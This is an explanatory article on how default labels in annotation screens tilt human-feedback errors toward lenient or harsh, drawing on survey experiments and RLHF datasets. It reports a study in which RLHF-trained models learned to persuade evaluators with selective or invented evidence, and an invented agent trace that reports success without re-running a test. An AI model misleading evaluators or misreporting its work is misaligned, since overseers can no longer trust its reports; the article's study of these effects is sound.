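# Default labels and the direction of error in human feedback datasets

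## What is a default label, and when does an error have a direction?

A default label is the label a dataset records when an annotator makes no explicit decision for or against it. Annotators, also called labellers, are people who judge the outputs of AI systems, for example by deciding which of two answers is better, whether a reply is harmful, or whether a step in a calculation is correct. These judgments are called human feedback, and developers train models on them. Annotators work on screens designed by other people, and many of these screens produce default labels. For example, an unticked box is recorded as "no problem", and an answer that software filled in beforehand stands unless somebody changes it.

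Errors that come from default labels tend to fall on one side. If leaving a screen blank means "no problem", an annotator who overlooks a threat records the reply as acceptable without clicking anything, but would have to click something to record a harmless reply as a threat. The size of this effect in AI feedback is harder to determine. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the design of feedback interfaces as closer to art than science, since there is little research on how small changes in them alter what people do.

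### Two kinds of reward model

Human judgments reach an AI system indirectly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the best-known version of the process. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. OpenAI then trained the language model to produce responses that earn a high number, so the contractors' mistakes could pass into the reward model and from there into the finished system. Developers still collect this sort of feedback. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as work that crowd workers do for the company.

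Most reward models learn from pairwise choices. The annotator sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one, and a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns the two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of first − score of second))

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%, and so do scores of 12 and 11, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. The labels used to train such a model are also relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, since one answer can be better than the other even when both are wrong.

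Other reward models learn from absolute labels, which mark each response on its own as, for example, correct or incorrect, or safe or unsafe. Training pushes the model's output towards 1 for responses with the good label and towards 0 for the rest, so the score estimates the probability that a response is acceptable. An outcome reward model scores a whole solution this way, and a process reward model scores each step. Default labels enter this kind of data most easily, because leaving a box unticked gives the response an absolute label.

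### Lenient and harsh errors

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) defines label noise as a difference between the label in the data and the true label. In practice, the "true" label is the verdict of a slower or better-informed judge. For example, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) treated the answers that readers settled on without a time limit as true, and compared them with the verdicts of people who had three minutes.

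When a label has only two values, acceptable and bad, an error is either lenient (bad content is labeled acceptable) or harsh (acceptable content is labeled bad).

| | The data say "acceptable" | The data say "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly bad** | Lenient error (a share L of this row) | Correct label |
| **Truly acceptable** | Correct label | Harsh error (a share H of this row) |

The lenient-error rate, L, is the share of truly bad items that the data show as acceptable. The harsh-error rate, H, is the share of truly acceptable items that the data show as bad. Noise is one-sided, or asymmetric, when L and H differ markedly. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) defines the same two rates under other symbols and requires them to add up to less than 1. This requirement rules out cases where a flag carries no information. For example, if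 L were 70% and H 30%, annotators would flag 30% of the bad items and 30% of the acceptable ones.

The familiar terms "false positive" and "false negative" are a poor substitute because their meaning depends on what people in a field are looking for. Moderators look for violations, so Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) counts the posts that Facebook and Instagram removed although they broke no rule. *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), uses the term the same way. People who check answers look for correct ones, so in Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of the automatic checkers that grade AI answers during training, a false positive is a wrong answer that earns a reward. Wen and colleagues likewise use "false positive rate" for the share of wrong answers that people accept. A false positive is therefore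 a harsh error in content moderation but a lenient one in answer checking. Feedback data for a chatbot may well contain both safety labels and correctness labels, and a single false-positive rate for all of them would add opposite mistakes together.

### How a default gets into the data

There are five common routes. The screens in the table are invented.

| Route | Screen | What goes into the data | Direction |
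|---|---|---|---|
| A blank counts as "no" | "Tick all that apply: insult, threat, false claim." The annotator ticks nothing. | No problem | Lenient, if there was one |
| A suggested answer stands | "Our model rated this answer CORRECT. Change if needed." The annotator clicks Next. | Correct | Lenient, if the suggestion was wrong |
| A stopping rule fills in the rest | "Click the first wrong step." The annotator clicks step 4 of 9. | Steps 1–3 correct, steps 4–9 incorrect | Harsh for any sound step after the fourth |
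| A merge rule absorbs the uncertain answer | "Is this reply safe? Yes / No / Unsure." The annotator picks Unsure. | Safe, because the export counts Unsure as Yes | Lenient, if the reply was unsafe |
| A missing value becomes a number | "Rate the harm from 0 (none) to 4." The annotator skips the slider. | 0 | Lenient, if there was harm |

Four of these screens lean lenient only because of how their questions are worded. If the first one instead read "Tick all that apply: accurate, polite, complete", a blank would count against the response, and the same oversight would be a harsh error. Both versions use the check-all format, where the annotator ticks what applies and leaves the rest blank. A forced-choice format requires an explicit yes or no for every item, so there are no blanks to interpret.

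*Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)* describes a screen in the annotation program Potato where annotators judge the steps of an AI agent's work. In the standard mode, the annotator clicks the first incorrect step, and the program marks every earlier step correct and every later one incorrect. The documentation recommends this mode to people who assume that an agent cannot recover from an error. If an agent does recover, the program still marks its correct later steps incorrect, though nobody judged them.

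Potato also has a mode in which the annotator rates each step separately. By default, it stores an unrated step as 0. But 0 means a neutral step in PRM800K, a widely used dataset of step-by-step labels, and an incorrect step in the two-class formula that Lambert gives for training a process reward model. Training code that expects the two-class format would therefore treat every skipped step as incorrect. If the user turns on neutral labels, Potato instead stores an unrated step as an empty value, which a trainer can drop.

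A pre-annotation is a label filled in beforehand for the annotator to accept or change. *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for systems that grade answers against a reference, told its annotators that the page "has been pre-annotated" and asked them to check the entries, correct any that did not match and click Next. The recorded label is the same whether an annotator agreed with an entry or clicked Next without checking it. The direction of the error depends on the pre-annotation. If the model that supplied it marks too many answers correct, inattentive annotators will too.

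The merge rule in the study by Wen and colleagues errs in the opposite direction from the invented one. Their evaluators rated their confidence that an answer was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and only ratings above 50% counted as approval. An undecided evaluator who chose 50% was therefore recorded as rejecting the answer. This is a harsh error when the answer is correct, but it gives wrong answers the right label by luck, so the rate at which these evaluators accepted wrong answers is, if anything, an underestimate. The effect should be small because the bonus scheme discouraged evaluators from choosing 50%.

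### A worked example: 1,000 responses

Suppose annotators review 1,000 chatbot responses on a check-all screen, and 200 of the responses are bad. The annotators miss 30% of the bad responses (L) and wrongly flag 2% of the good ones (H).

| | Unmarked | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly bad** | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| **Truly acceptable** | 784 | 16 | 800 |
| **Total** | 844 | 156 | 1,000 |

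Somebody who has only the dataset sees the bottom row, and would conclude that 15.6% of the responses are bad when the real figure is 20%. The labels are right for 924 of the 1,000 responses, but nobody could tell the direction of the errors from this 92.4% accuracy. A second team might miss only 16 of the bad responses and wrongly flag 60 of the good ones. Its accuracy would also be 92.4%, but its dataset would show 244 bad responses instead of 156.

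The second team also shows that error counts can mislead. Most of its errors are harsh, but its two rates are nearly equal (L is 8%, H is 7.5%), so its noise is not one-sided in the sense defined above. It makes more harsh errors because its data has four times as many good responses as bad ones.

Spot checks can mislead in a similar way. An auditor who rechecked 100 of the first team's flags and 100 of its blanks would expect to find about ten mistakes among the flags and seven among the blanks, and might conclude that the annotators were a little too strict. But the 60 bad responses they missed are 30% of all bad responses, though only 7% of all unmarked ones. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports these quantities separately for three types of automatic checker. In all three, a substantial share of the answers that passed were wrong, but the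 share of wrong answers caught ranged from 9–13%, for a language model checking its own work on olympiad problems, to 82–91%, for public tests of computer code. L therefore ranged from about 90% down to 9–18%.

Some real cases are more extreme than the example. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) audited the default moderation service of the social network Bluesky, where a post that the service does not label stays up as normal. They drew 1,000 posts at random and judged 27 unsafe. The service had labelled 6 of the 27 and none of the other 973, so L is 78%, H is zero and accuracy is 97.9%. A service that never labelled anything would have been 97.3% accurate. The paper's authors judged the posts themselves, and 27 posts allow only a rough estimate of L, but sampling error cannot explain so wide a gap between L and H.

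### Errors that depend on the content

L and H are averages, so different patterns of error can produce the same value. Suppose 100 of the 200 bad responses are clumsy and 100 are fluent and confident. The annotators might miss 30 of each, or they might miss 10 of the clumsy ones and 50 of the fluent ones. In both cases L is 30% and the table of totals is the same.

The first case is constant-rate noise, which the literature calls class-conditional, where L and H are the same for every item of a class. A web page that occasionally failed to save a tick would produce this kind of noise, since the fault is unrelated to what the annotator was reading. The second case is content-dependent noise, where the error rates vary with features of the item. Islam and colleagues call this instance-dependent noise and regard it as more realistic, because people mislabel difficult or ambiguous items more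 often than easy ones.

The experiment by Wen and colleagues shows how much L can change when only the content changes. Evaluators read a long passage, a question about it, and a language model's answer with a supporting argument, and had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. The researchers compared the model's outputs before and after training it on a reward model built from human evaluations. On questions that both versions got wrong, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the answers before the training and 65.1% afterwards. With a different reward model, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The questions and the time limit stayed the same, but after training the arguments more often relied on selective or invented evidence and seemed more coherent.

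Gupta and Joshi make the same distinction for automatic checkers. They treat an error as random if its probability depends on nothing about the question or the response except whether the response is right. An error is systematic if it depends on some other property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A model in training can learn to produce either, but it has nothing to learn from random errors.

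## Why do annotators leave the default in place?

Survey researchers studied this question long before anyone labelled chatbot replies. Web and paper questionnaires often ask people to check all the options that apply, but telephone interviewers cannot show a list, so they ask for a yes or no to each item. Designers used to switch between the two formats, assuming people would answer both the same way. Sudman and Bradburn challenged this assumption in 1982, partly because a blank box is ambiguous. *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* (Smyth, Dillman and colleagues, 2006) repeats their three explanations for a blank: the option does not apply, the person is undecided about it, or the person overlooked it.

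An annotator might leave a box marked "threat" blank because the reply contains no threat, because they can't decide whether "you'll regret this" is one, or because they stopped reading the list before reaching that box. A dataset that stores every blank as "no problem" gives all three cases the same label.

### What happens when people must answer every item

To measure how much the format matters, Smyth and colleagues randomly assigned students at Washington State University to different versions of the same questionnaires. The questions covered subjects such as campus services, sports teams and admission criteria, and each offered 9 to 15 options. Across 16 comparisons, students marked an average of 4.1 options per question on check-all lists and 5.0 when they had to answer each item. The forced-choice average was higher in every comparison, and the difference was statistically significant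 in all but one (p = 0.054).

Forced choice also took about two and a half times as long. Students spent some of that time clicking "no", but Smyth and colleagues argue that they also thought harder about each option. On the check-all lists, students who took longer than average marked 5.6 options and the others marked 3.7. Under forced choice, speed made little difference (5.2 against 5.0). The timings alone are weak evidence, since ticking more options takes more time. The order of the options is better evidence. In eight of the ten questions shown in both orders, faster students on the check-all lists ticked an option more often when it was near the top than near the bottom. Survey researchers call this satisficing, or settling for an answer that is good enough.

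*When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply* (Lau and Kennedy, 2019) describes a larger test that the Pew Research Center ran in 2018. It asked 4,581 American adults about twelve unpleasant events, such as losing a job or being refused health insurance cover. Half of them saw check-all lists, and half had to answer yes or no to each event. The forced-choice group reported all twelve events more often, by 8 percentage points on average. For example, 52% of the forced-choice group said that a mechanic or home repairer had overcharged them, compared with 36% of the check-all group.

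The six events that people reported about themselves kept the same order from most to least common, and only two of the six family events swapped places. Either format therefore works for finding out which problems are most common, but the choice matters to anyone who needs the right answer for each person or the right label for each chatbot reply.

### Why the size of the gap varies

Other experiments have found much larger and much smaller gaps. *Revisiting "yes/no" versus "check all that apply"* (Nicolaas, Campanelli and colleagues, 2015) asked British adults which policies would reduce poverty and what they liked about their neighbourhood. The share of options that people endorsed was 25 percentage points higher with forced choice for the poverty questions and 23 points higher for the neighbourhood questions. *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items*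 (Lewis and Sauro) asked Americans which well-known shopping websites they had used. It found no difference when the yes/no items appeared together in a grid, and a statistically insignificant gap of 3.1 points when they appeared one after another.

| Experiment | Subject | Endorsed, check-all | Endorsed, forced choice | Share of forced-choice "yes" answers missing from the check-all list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
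| Smyth and colleagues | Student life and opinions | 33% | 40% | 18% |
| Lau and Kennedy | Unpleasant events | 24% | 31% | 24% |
| Nicolaas and colleagues | Ways to reduce poverty | 36% | 61% | 41% |
| Nicolaas and colleagues | Likes about the neighbourhood | 49% | 72% | 32% |
| Lewis and Sauro, grid | Websites used | 54% | 54% | 0% |
| Lewis and Sauro, one by one | Websites used | 55% | 59% | 5% |

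The last column is the gap divided by the forced-choice figure. If the forced-choice answers were all correct, this ratio would be a rough estimate of L for a check-all screen on which people tick problems. The Pew row uses rounded figures for each event, which give an average gap of 7.3 points.

Lewis and Sauro recommend check-all lists for research on how people use products, partly because they judge most of the earlier gaps to be small and partly because their participants strongly preferred these lists. They put the gap in the Washington State experiments at only 0.8 points, but they got this figure by dividing the average number of ticks per question by the total number of options across all the questions. Dividing by the average number of options per question, 12.5, gives the 33% and 40% in the table. The gap is then about 7 points, close to Pew's.

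They also suggest that grids may produce smaller gaps than separate questions. The subject of the questions seems to matter at least as much. Most people can easily say whether they have used Amazon, and the lists in this experiment had only four or six entries, so there was little to overlook. Opinions and vague descriptions leave more room for doubt. Among the Washington State students, forced choice raised the number of possessions they reported only from 6.4 to 6.7, but it raised the number of phrases they thought described the campus from 4.4 to 6.6. In an earlier Pew experiment, 44% of people ticked "honor and duty are my core values" as a description of themselves, while 78% said yes to it under forced choice. The pattern has exceptions, since students also reported about a third more memberships of student groups under forced choice. Still, labels such as "biased" or "disrespectful"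 are more like the campus descriptions than a list of websites, so a check-all screen for them is likely to miss more labels that apply than Lewis and Sauro's results suggest.

### Does forced choice make people say yes too often?

The extra yes answers improve the data only if they are correct. Some people tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, a habit called acquiescence. If acquiescence explained the gap, the check-all answers would be the accurate ones, and asking annotators "Does this reply contain a threat?" would produce harsh errors.

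Smyth and colleagues tested whether undecided students had been saying yes to be agreeable by adding a third answer, "don't know" or "neutral", to two of their forced-choice questions. If they had, the new answer should have drawn people away from "yes". It did not for either question, and on the one about sports teams it mostly drew people away from "no".

Pew dealt with the problem by choosing events that people have no reason to invent. People may well hide that they were treated for addiction, but few would claim treatment they never had. Pew also wrote out the answer options in full ("Yes, has happened to me"), which makes thoughtless agreement less likely. Lau and Kennedy therefore treat the higher figures as more accurate. This is a reasonable inference, but they had no records to check the answers against. Smyth and colleagues had none either, and say they cannot be certain which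 format is more accurate.

The British study gives the objection more support. Nicolaas and colleagues interviewed 37 of their survey participants about how they had reached their answers. People whose real answer was somewhere in the middle ("it depends", "hopefully") had said yes much more often than no. Nearly all of those who admitted to answering without much thought had also said yes. The researchers had deliberately recruited many people who had agreed with contradictory statements, so the interviews probably overstate how common this is. The wording of their questions also encouraged agreement more than the American wording did. "Would increasing pensions reduce poverty?" mentions only one side, whereas Smyth and colleagues asked whether each description "does or does not" fit the campus.

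The British data also lacked the signs of hurried reading that Smyth and colleagues had found. People who spent a long time on the check-all list of poverty policies still endorsed only 3.7 of the eight, compared with 5.3 under forced choice, and faster respondents did not favor policies at the top of the list. Some of the 25-point gap may therefore reflect a tendency to say yes under forced choice, rather than policies that people supported but left unchecked. Pew's figure of about a quarter is a safer estimate of what a check-all list misses, at least when the question is concrete.

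In Smyth's test, undecided people seem to have chosen "no" when they had no third option, while in the British interviews they chose "yes". Forced choice therefore makes it possible to see when an annotator has overlooked an item, but not what an undecided annotator meant by an answer. It also works only if the software requires an answer. On average, 2.7% of the people in Smyth's forced-choice groups ticked only the yeses and left the "no" column blank, as they would on a check-all list. On one question, 11.3% did so.

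### When one answer takes more work

Even when annotators have to select an answer explicitly, one answer can take less work than the others. Many annotation tools prompt for more information after a flag, such as the category of harm, the offending passage or a written reason. An annotator who chooses "no problem" goes straight to the next item.

Survey researchers know this situation from filter questions, which decide whether a person has to answer further questions. A survey might ask "Did you buy a coat this year?" and follow every yes with questions about the price, the shop and the date. People soon notice that a yes brings more work and start to say no, a habit called motivated misreporting. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) cite experiments by Kreuter and colleagues (2011) and Eckman and colleagues (2014) as evidence for it, and expected annotators to behave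 the same way.

Motivated misreporting need not involve deliberate lying. Suppose an annotator flags every reply that seems more likely than not to be harmful. If each flag opens a form that takes a minute to fill in, the annotator may begin to flag only the clear cases. More harmful replies then pass, so L rises, but some harmless replies that looked doubtful also pass, so H falls. The annotator may be no less accurate than before, even though the dataset has become more lenient. Overlooking a box, by contrast, loses correct flags without preventing many false ones.

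*Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports that labels in a hate speech task varied with the screen layout. Annotators also became slightly less likely to label a statement hateful or offensive as they worked through the task. Learned avoidance might explain this drift too, but the annotators may instead have grown tired or used to the language.

### When problems are rare

People also need more evidence before they report something they seldom see. Wolfe and colleagues described this in 2005 for visual search, where a person scans a picture for a target. The usual example is airport staff looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, who miss a larger share of the weapons when fewer bags contain one.

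Labelling is a different task, because the annotator usually judges one item instead of hunting through a cluttered picture. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, show that the effect survives this change. Students looked at images of single white blood cells and decided whether each was cancerous. The researchers told them beforehand what share of the next batch would be cancerous. When the share was 10%, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. As the share rose, they missed fewer and wrongly flagged more healthy ones, and when it reached 90% they flagged more than half of the healthy cells. (The paper's introduction describes both kinds of error as more common when targets are rare, but its results show false alarms falling.)

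Rare problems raise L and lower H. This effect appeared in the experiment even though students had to choose an answer each time and neither answer was a default, so a forced-choice screen would not remove it. A check-all screen would probably add omissions of its own. The results also imply that the lean can reverse. Annotators who review a batch of conversations selected as probably harmful may come to expect harm and flag too much.

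Asking more people does not reliably help, because they all lean in the same direction. If each of three annotators has a probability p of recognising a cancerous cell, the probability that at least two of them do so is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This is higher than p when p is above 50% and lower when p is below 50%. At the 10% share, the students recognised 48.9% of the cancerous cells, and with that as p, the formula gives 48.4%. The formula assumes that every annotator is equally good and that all cells are equally hard, but the real data showed the same pattern when Epping and colleagues combined the votes of up to seven students. Larger groups missed more cancerous cells at the 10% share and fewer in the batches where individuals were usually right.

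A second experiment used DiagnosUs, a commercial platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Of the images that needed labels, 20% showed cancerous cells. The 290 participants also saw images with known answers, mixed in at random, and learned after each of these whether they had been right. When 20% of these feedback images were cancerous, individuals missed 35–40% of the cancerous cells among the unlabelled images and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the healthy ones. When half of the feedback images were cancerous, other participants adjusted to that rate, missing fewer cancerous cells and raising more false alarms on the same unlabelled images.

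This is close to ordinary annotation work, where project managers often mix in items with known answers to check quality. The usual safeguards also failed to remove the errors. Among participants who answered yes or no and saw the 20% feedback, combining nine judgments per image still left 28% of the cancerous cells unflagged, and image classifiers trained on those combined labels missed 24%.

These percentages may not carry over from cell images to chatbot replies, which take longer to read and often have no agreed answer. But harmful content can be much rarer than one item in ten. In the random sample of Bluesky posts that Singh and colleagues audited, only 2.7% were unsafe, so annotators working through such a sample would reasonably expect the next post to be fine.

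### When software suggests the answer

In an experiment on how people check pre-annotations, Beck and colleagues showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a claim above it, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and participants had to say whether the claim was correct. The researchers, rather than an AI, had written the claims, so they knew which ones were wrong.

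They varied three features of the task independently, which produced eight groups:

- Some participants who rejected a claim had to type in the correct value, while others only had to reject it.
- The first three claims were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could earn a bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Only the other seven tables counted towards the results. Four had wrong claims and three had correct ones. Accepting a wrong claim is a lenient error, and rejecting a correct one is a harsh error.

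Participants who had to type in a value rejected fewer claims. They accepted more of the wrong ones, as motivated misreporting would predict, but they also rejected fewer of the correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who did not have to type anything, a statistically significant difference in the simple comparison (p = 0.028). After controlling for age, attitudes to AI, time spent and other characteristics, the researchers found no change in accuracy but still found fewer rejections and fewer harsh errors.

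The mix of tables shows how large the shift in harsh errors must have been. With four wrong claims and three correct ones,

accuracy = [4 × (1 − L) + 3 × (1 − H)] / 7

For accuracy to rise by 2 points with L unchanged, H would have to fall by nearly 5 points. L rose, so H must have fallen by more. The result also depends on the proportion of claims that were wrong. If nearly all of them had been, the same shift towards acceptance would have lowered accuracy.

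Neither result is in the abstract, where Beck and colleagues mention only that the typing requirement reduced engagement and led people to accept more wrong suggestions. Both are also missing from the abstract of the version that Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) published in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. The full results suggest that the requirement made people more reluctant to reject any suggestion, whether it was wrong or right. Somebody who read only the abstract would conclude instead that the extra effort made people worse at the task.

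Participants' attitudes to AI made a similar difference. Sceptics accepted fewer wrong claims and rejected more correct ones than participants who liked AI, and they were more accurate overall. The bonus had no clear effect, and people whose first three claims were all wrong were about as trusting afterwards as people whose first three were all correct.

How often participants caught a mistake depended heavily on its kind. They caught 82% of the claims with a misspelt or invented number, about 77% of those that took a number from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. L was therefore 18% for the most obvious mistakes and 69% for the ones that required understanding. This is clearly content-dependent noise, since annotators are most likely to leave a default in place when they cannot easily see why it is wrong.

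Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment cannot show how many of these errors the suggestions caused. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) included such a group. They asked 410 people to label excerpts from recorded conversations, many of them about health and vaccination in New York. Annotators selected every theme that applied to an excerpt, or none. Some worked without suggestions, some saw a list of themes suggested by a language model, and some saw the suggested themes already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each excerpt.

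Of the themes GPT-4 picked for the New York excerpts, a majority of annotators chose 40% without suggestions and 81–87% with them. All five annotators agreed on 8% of the model's themes when they worked alone and on 38% when the form highlighted them. The plain list also had a strong effect, even though annotators still had to select each theme themselves. The suggestions must therefore have changed what many annotators thought, or at least what they were willing to mark. Annotators with suggestions were no faster than those without, so saving time does not explain the change.

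The experiment shows that agreement can be misleading. When Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against labels from people who had worked alone, it got 0.47 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It got 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A project manager who saw five annotators agree with each other and with the model might take this as proof of quality, even though all of them had started from the same suggestion. The experiment does not show that the suggestions made the labels worse, because the themes are a matter of interpretation and there was no answer key.

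Annotators who accept wrong suggestions should end up with the same errors. Beck and colleagues cite a 2010 study of grammatical labelling by Fort and Sagot as finding that errors after pre-annotation form patterns, while people working without it make more random errors. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes a similar effect in an experiment where the researchers controlled the bias. Participants who chose between job applicants without help showed little bias. When a simulated AI system gave severely biased recommendations, about 90% of participants' choices matched them.

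A check-all list usually leads people to mark fewer labels, but suggestions can reverse that effect. When Schroeder's annotators worked alone, the label for basing vaccine decisions on data ended up on 4 of the 200 New York excerpts. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions, it ended up on 19, although the boxes still started blank. If the label had been "harmful" and the model had suggested it too often, the errors would have been harsh. Effort, habit and trust explain why people go along with a default, but the direction of the resulting errors depends on what the default is.

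## What do datasets record for content nobody marked?

When an annotator leaves something blank, the program that saves the work still has to put something in the file. It may record "no problem" or "not judged", and some programs record a number that could mean either. A setting or a line of code usually determines what gets recorded, and the annotator never sees the result.

### One trace under three settings

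Potato's documentation lists the values the tool stores, so we can trace a blank to the training file. In the invented example in the table, an AI agent takes six steps to try to fix a program that fails a test. The annotator notices the mistake in step 3, overlooks the one in step 6, and finds step 2 pointless but harmless.

| Step | True verdict | First-error mode | Each step rated, two labels | Each step rated, three labels |
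|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the failing test | Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Reads it again | Neutral | 1 | 0 (skipped) | 0 (chosen) |
| 3. Edits the wrong function | Incorrect | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4. Runs the test, which fails | Correct | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Undoes the edit and repairs the right function | Correct | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6. Reports success without running the test again | Incorrect | −1 | 0 (skipped) | null (skipped) |

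In first-error mode (the standard one), the annotator clicks step 3 and Potato labels the other steps. The labels on steps 4 and 5 are harsh errors, and step 6 gets the right label by chance. If the annotator had missed step 3 and clicked step 6, steps 1 to 5 would be labeled correct, and the label on step 3 would be a lenient error.

With two labels, the annotator skips step 2 because neither button fits, and Potato stores a 0 for both skipped steps, 2 and 6. The resulting label is too harsh for step 2 if the training code treats 0 as incorrect, and too lenient for step 6 if it treats 0 as neutral.

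With three labels, the file contains no wrong verdicts, and dropping step 6 loses only one example of a bad step. But if a script replaces empty values with 0, step 6 ends up labeled neutral.

The exported file makes it hard to tell whether a 0 is a neutral label or a skipped step. In the documentation's example, a record contains the item, the annotator, the mode and the rewards, but not whether neutral labels were enabled. The documentation also describes an exported 0 as a deliberate neutral label, which is true only if neutral labels were enabled. Anyone who applied this description to a two-label file would mistake every skipped step for one the annotator had judged neutral.

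In first-error mode, an annotator has no wrong step to click when a trace contains no mistakes. Neutral labels are unavailable in this mode, so under the documented rules Potato would apparently store the trace as a row of zeros, just like a trace the annotator skipped.

### Text that nobody highlighted

Some feedback projects ask people to highlight the faulty parts of an answer. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had workers highlight two kinds of fault in a language model's answers to factual questions: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, and facts that were wrong or that the supplied passages did not support. Workers reported missing information separately, for the answer as a whole. The researchers then split each answer into pieces and labelled a piece "has error" if a highlight of the relevant kind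 overlapped it, and "no error" otherwise. The reward models trained on these labels gave +1 to every piece they classified as free of error and −1 to the others.

A false sentence that a worker overlooked entered the training data as an example of a correct one. Workers also had to write a corrected answer that addressed everything they had highlighted, so each highlight meant more work. Motivated misreporting would predict that workers skipped some highlights to avoid that work, though Wu and colleagues did not test for this. The overlap rule can also cause correct text to be labeled as wrong, since a highlight that runs one word past a comma marks the next piece as an error too.

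In one case, the researchers did separate "not checked" from "nothing wrong". They had told workers not to check the facts in text already highlighted as irrelevant, so when they trained the reward model for facts, they left out sentences that had only an irrelevance highlight. Their instructions let them identify these unchecked sentences. They couldn't do the same for unmarked sentences that a worker had only skimmed, because those look the same in the data as sentences the worker checked carefully.

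Wu and colleagues do not report how many faults went unmarked. The labels were still useful, because the language model trained with them made fewer factual errors than one trained on pairwise choices from the same group of workers.

The later paper *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) avoids labelling unmarked text. Annotators marked what they liked and what they disliked. A language model then rewrote the disliked parts one after another, and each pair of neighbouring versions became a training example in which the later version is the better one. Unmarked text should be much the same in both versions, so a mistake the annotator overlooked does not get a good label of its own.

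### Fourteen harm categories and one safety label

Safety datasets often combine many judgments into a single label. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes 333,963 labelled pairs of a question and a chatbot's answer. Annotators judged each pair against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and animal abuse, and a pair counted as safe only if they confirmed that it posed no risk in any category. The paper describes the task as "a series of binary choice questions", so annotators may have answered "no" explicitly instead of leaving boxes blank.

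The long list affects the direction of error in either format. Suppose annotators wrongly flag a harmless pair with probability h in each category, and that these mistakes are independent. Then

H = 1 − (1 − h)¹⁴

If h is 1%, H is 13%. For a harmful pair that falls under k categories, each of which annotators miss with probability m,

L = mᵏ

If m is 30%, L is 30% for a pair with one kind of harm and 9% for a pair with two. In practice L falls less than this, because the categories overlap and somebody who misses hate speech will often miss discrimination in the same answer. If blanks count as "no", people will seldom flag anything by accident, so h is close to zero and the verdict tends to be too lenient. If people have to answer all 14 questions, occasional wrong clicks add up to more harsh errors.

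The quality checks would not have shown which direction the errors ran. The research team accepted a batch if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels in a sample from it. About 55% of the dataset's pairs are labeled "unsafe". If the 90% refers to this label and the team's verdicts were right, a typical batch could pass with L at 18% and H at zero, or with H at 22% and L at zero.

The safety labels also constrained a second stage, in which annotators ranked several answers to the same question by harmlessness. Annotators could see the labels and had to rank every answer labeled safe above every answer labeled unsafe. If a label looked wrong, they could flag it for the researchers to recheck. Unless its label was flagged and corrected, an answer whose one threat had gone unnoticed would rank above every answer labeled unsafe, including milder ones.

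Ouyang and colleagues collected similar judgments when they evaluated their models. Labellers gave each response an overall score from 1 to 7 and recorded eleven properties, which the paper lists as binary. Most of these are faults, such as violent content or harmful advice, but one, whether the response satisfies a constraint in the instruction, is a merit. If the screen required a click on yes or no, an overlooked property would show up as a missing answer. If a blank counted as no, overlooking violent content would make a response look better than it was, while overlooking a satisfied constraint would make it look worse. The format of a stored value does not show which kind of screen produced it.

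Software can also copy a default from one label to another. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a safety classifier whose training data came with human verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe" but no harm categories. The paper reports that GPT-4.1 chose one of 14 categories for each unsafe item, while safe items became "benign" by default, without a query to the model. This saves money, but it skips the one later step that might have caught a threat a person had overlooked. If a person had labeled a harmless item "unsafe", GPT-4.1 saw that label and had to pick a harm. In both cases the second label only repeats the first, so it doesn't confirm that the first was right.

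### Gaps in a test set

Defaults also matter in test sets, where the labels determine which model looks best. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's moderation system and the public test set released with it, which contains 1,680 texts and covers eight categories, such as hate, self-harm and graphic violence. A missing value for a category may mean that the text is free of that kind of content or that nobody judged it for that category.

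Later users have left little room for "not judged", and under their rules any missing label counts as a "no". *Llama Guard* (2023), which presents a safety classifier for chatbot conversations, describes each category as a binary flag. *PolyGuard* (2025) counts a text as unsafe if any category on its list is true. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) divides all 1,680 texts into 1,158 safe and 522 unsafe ones.

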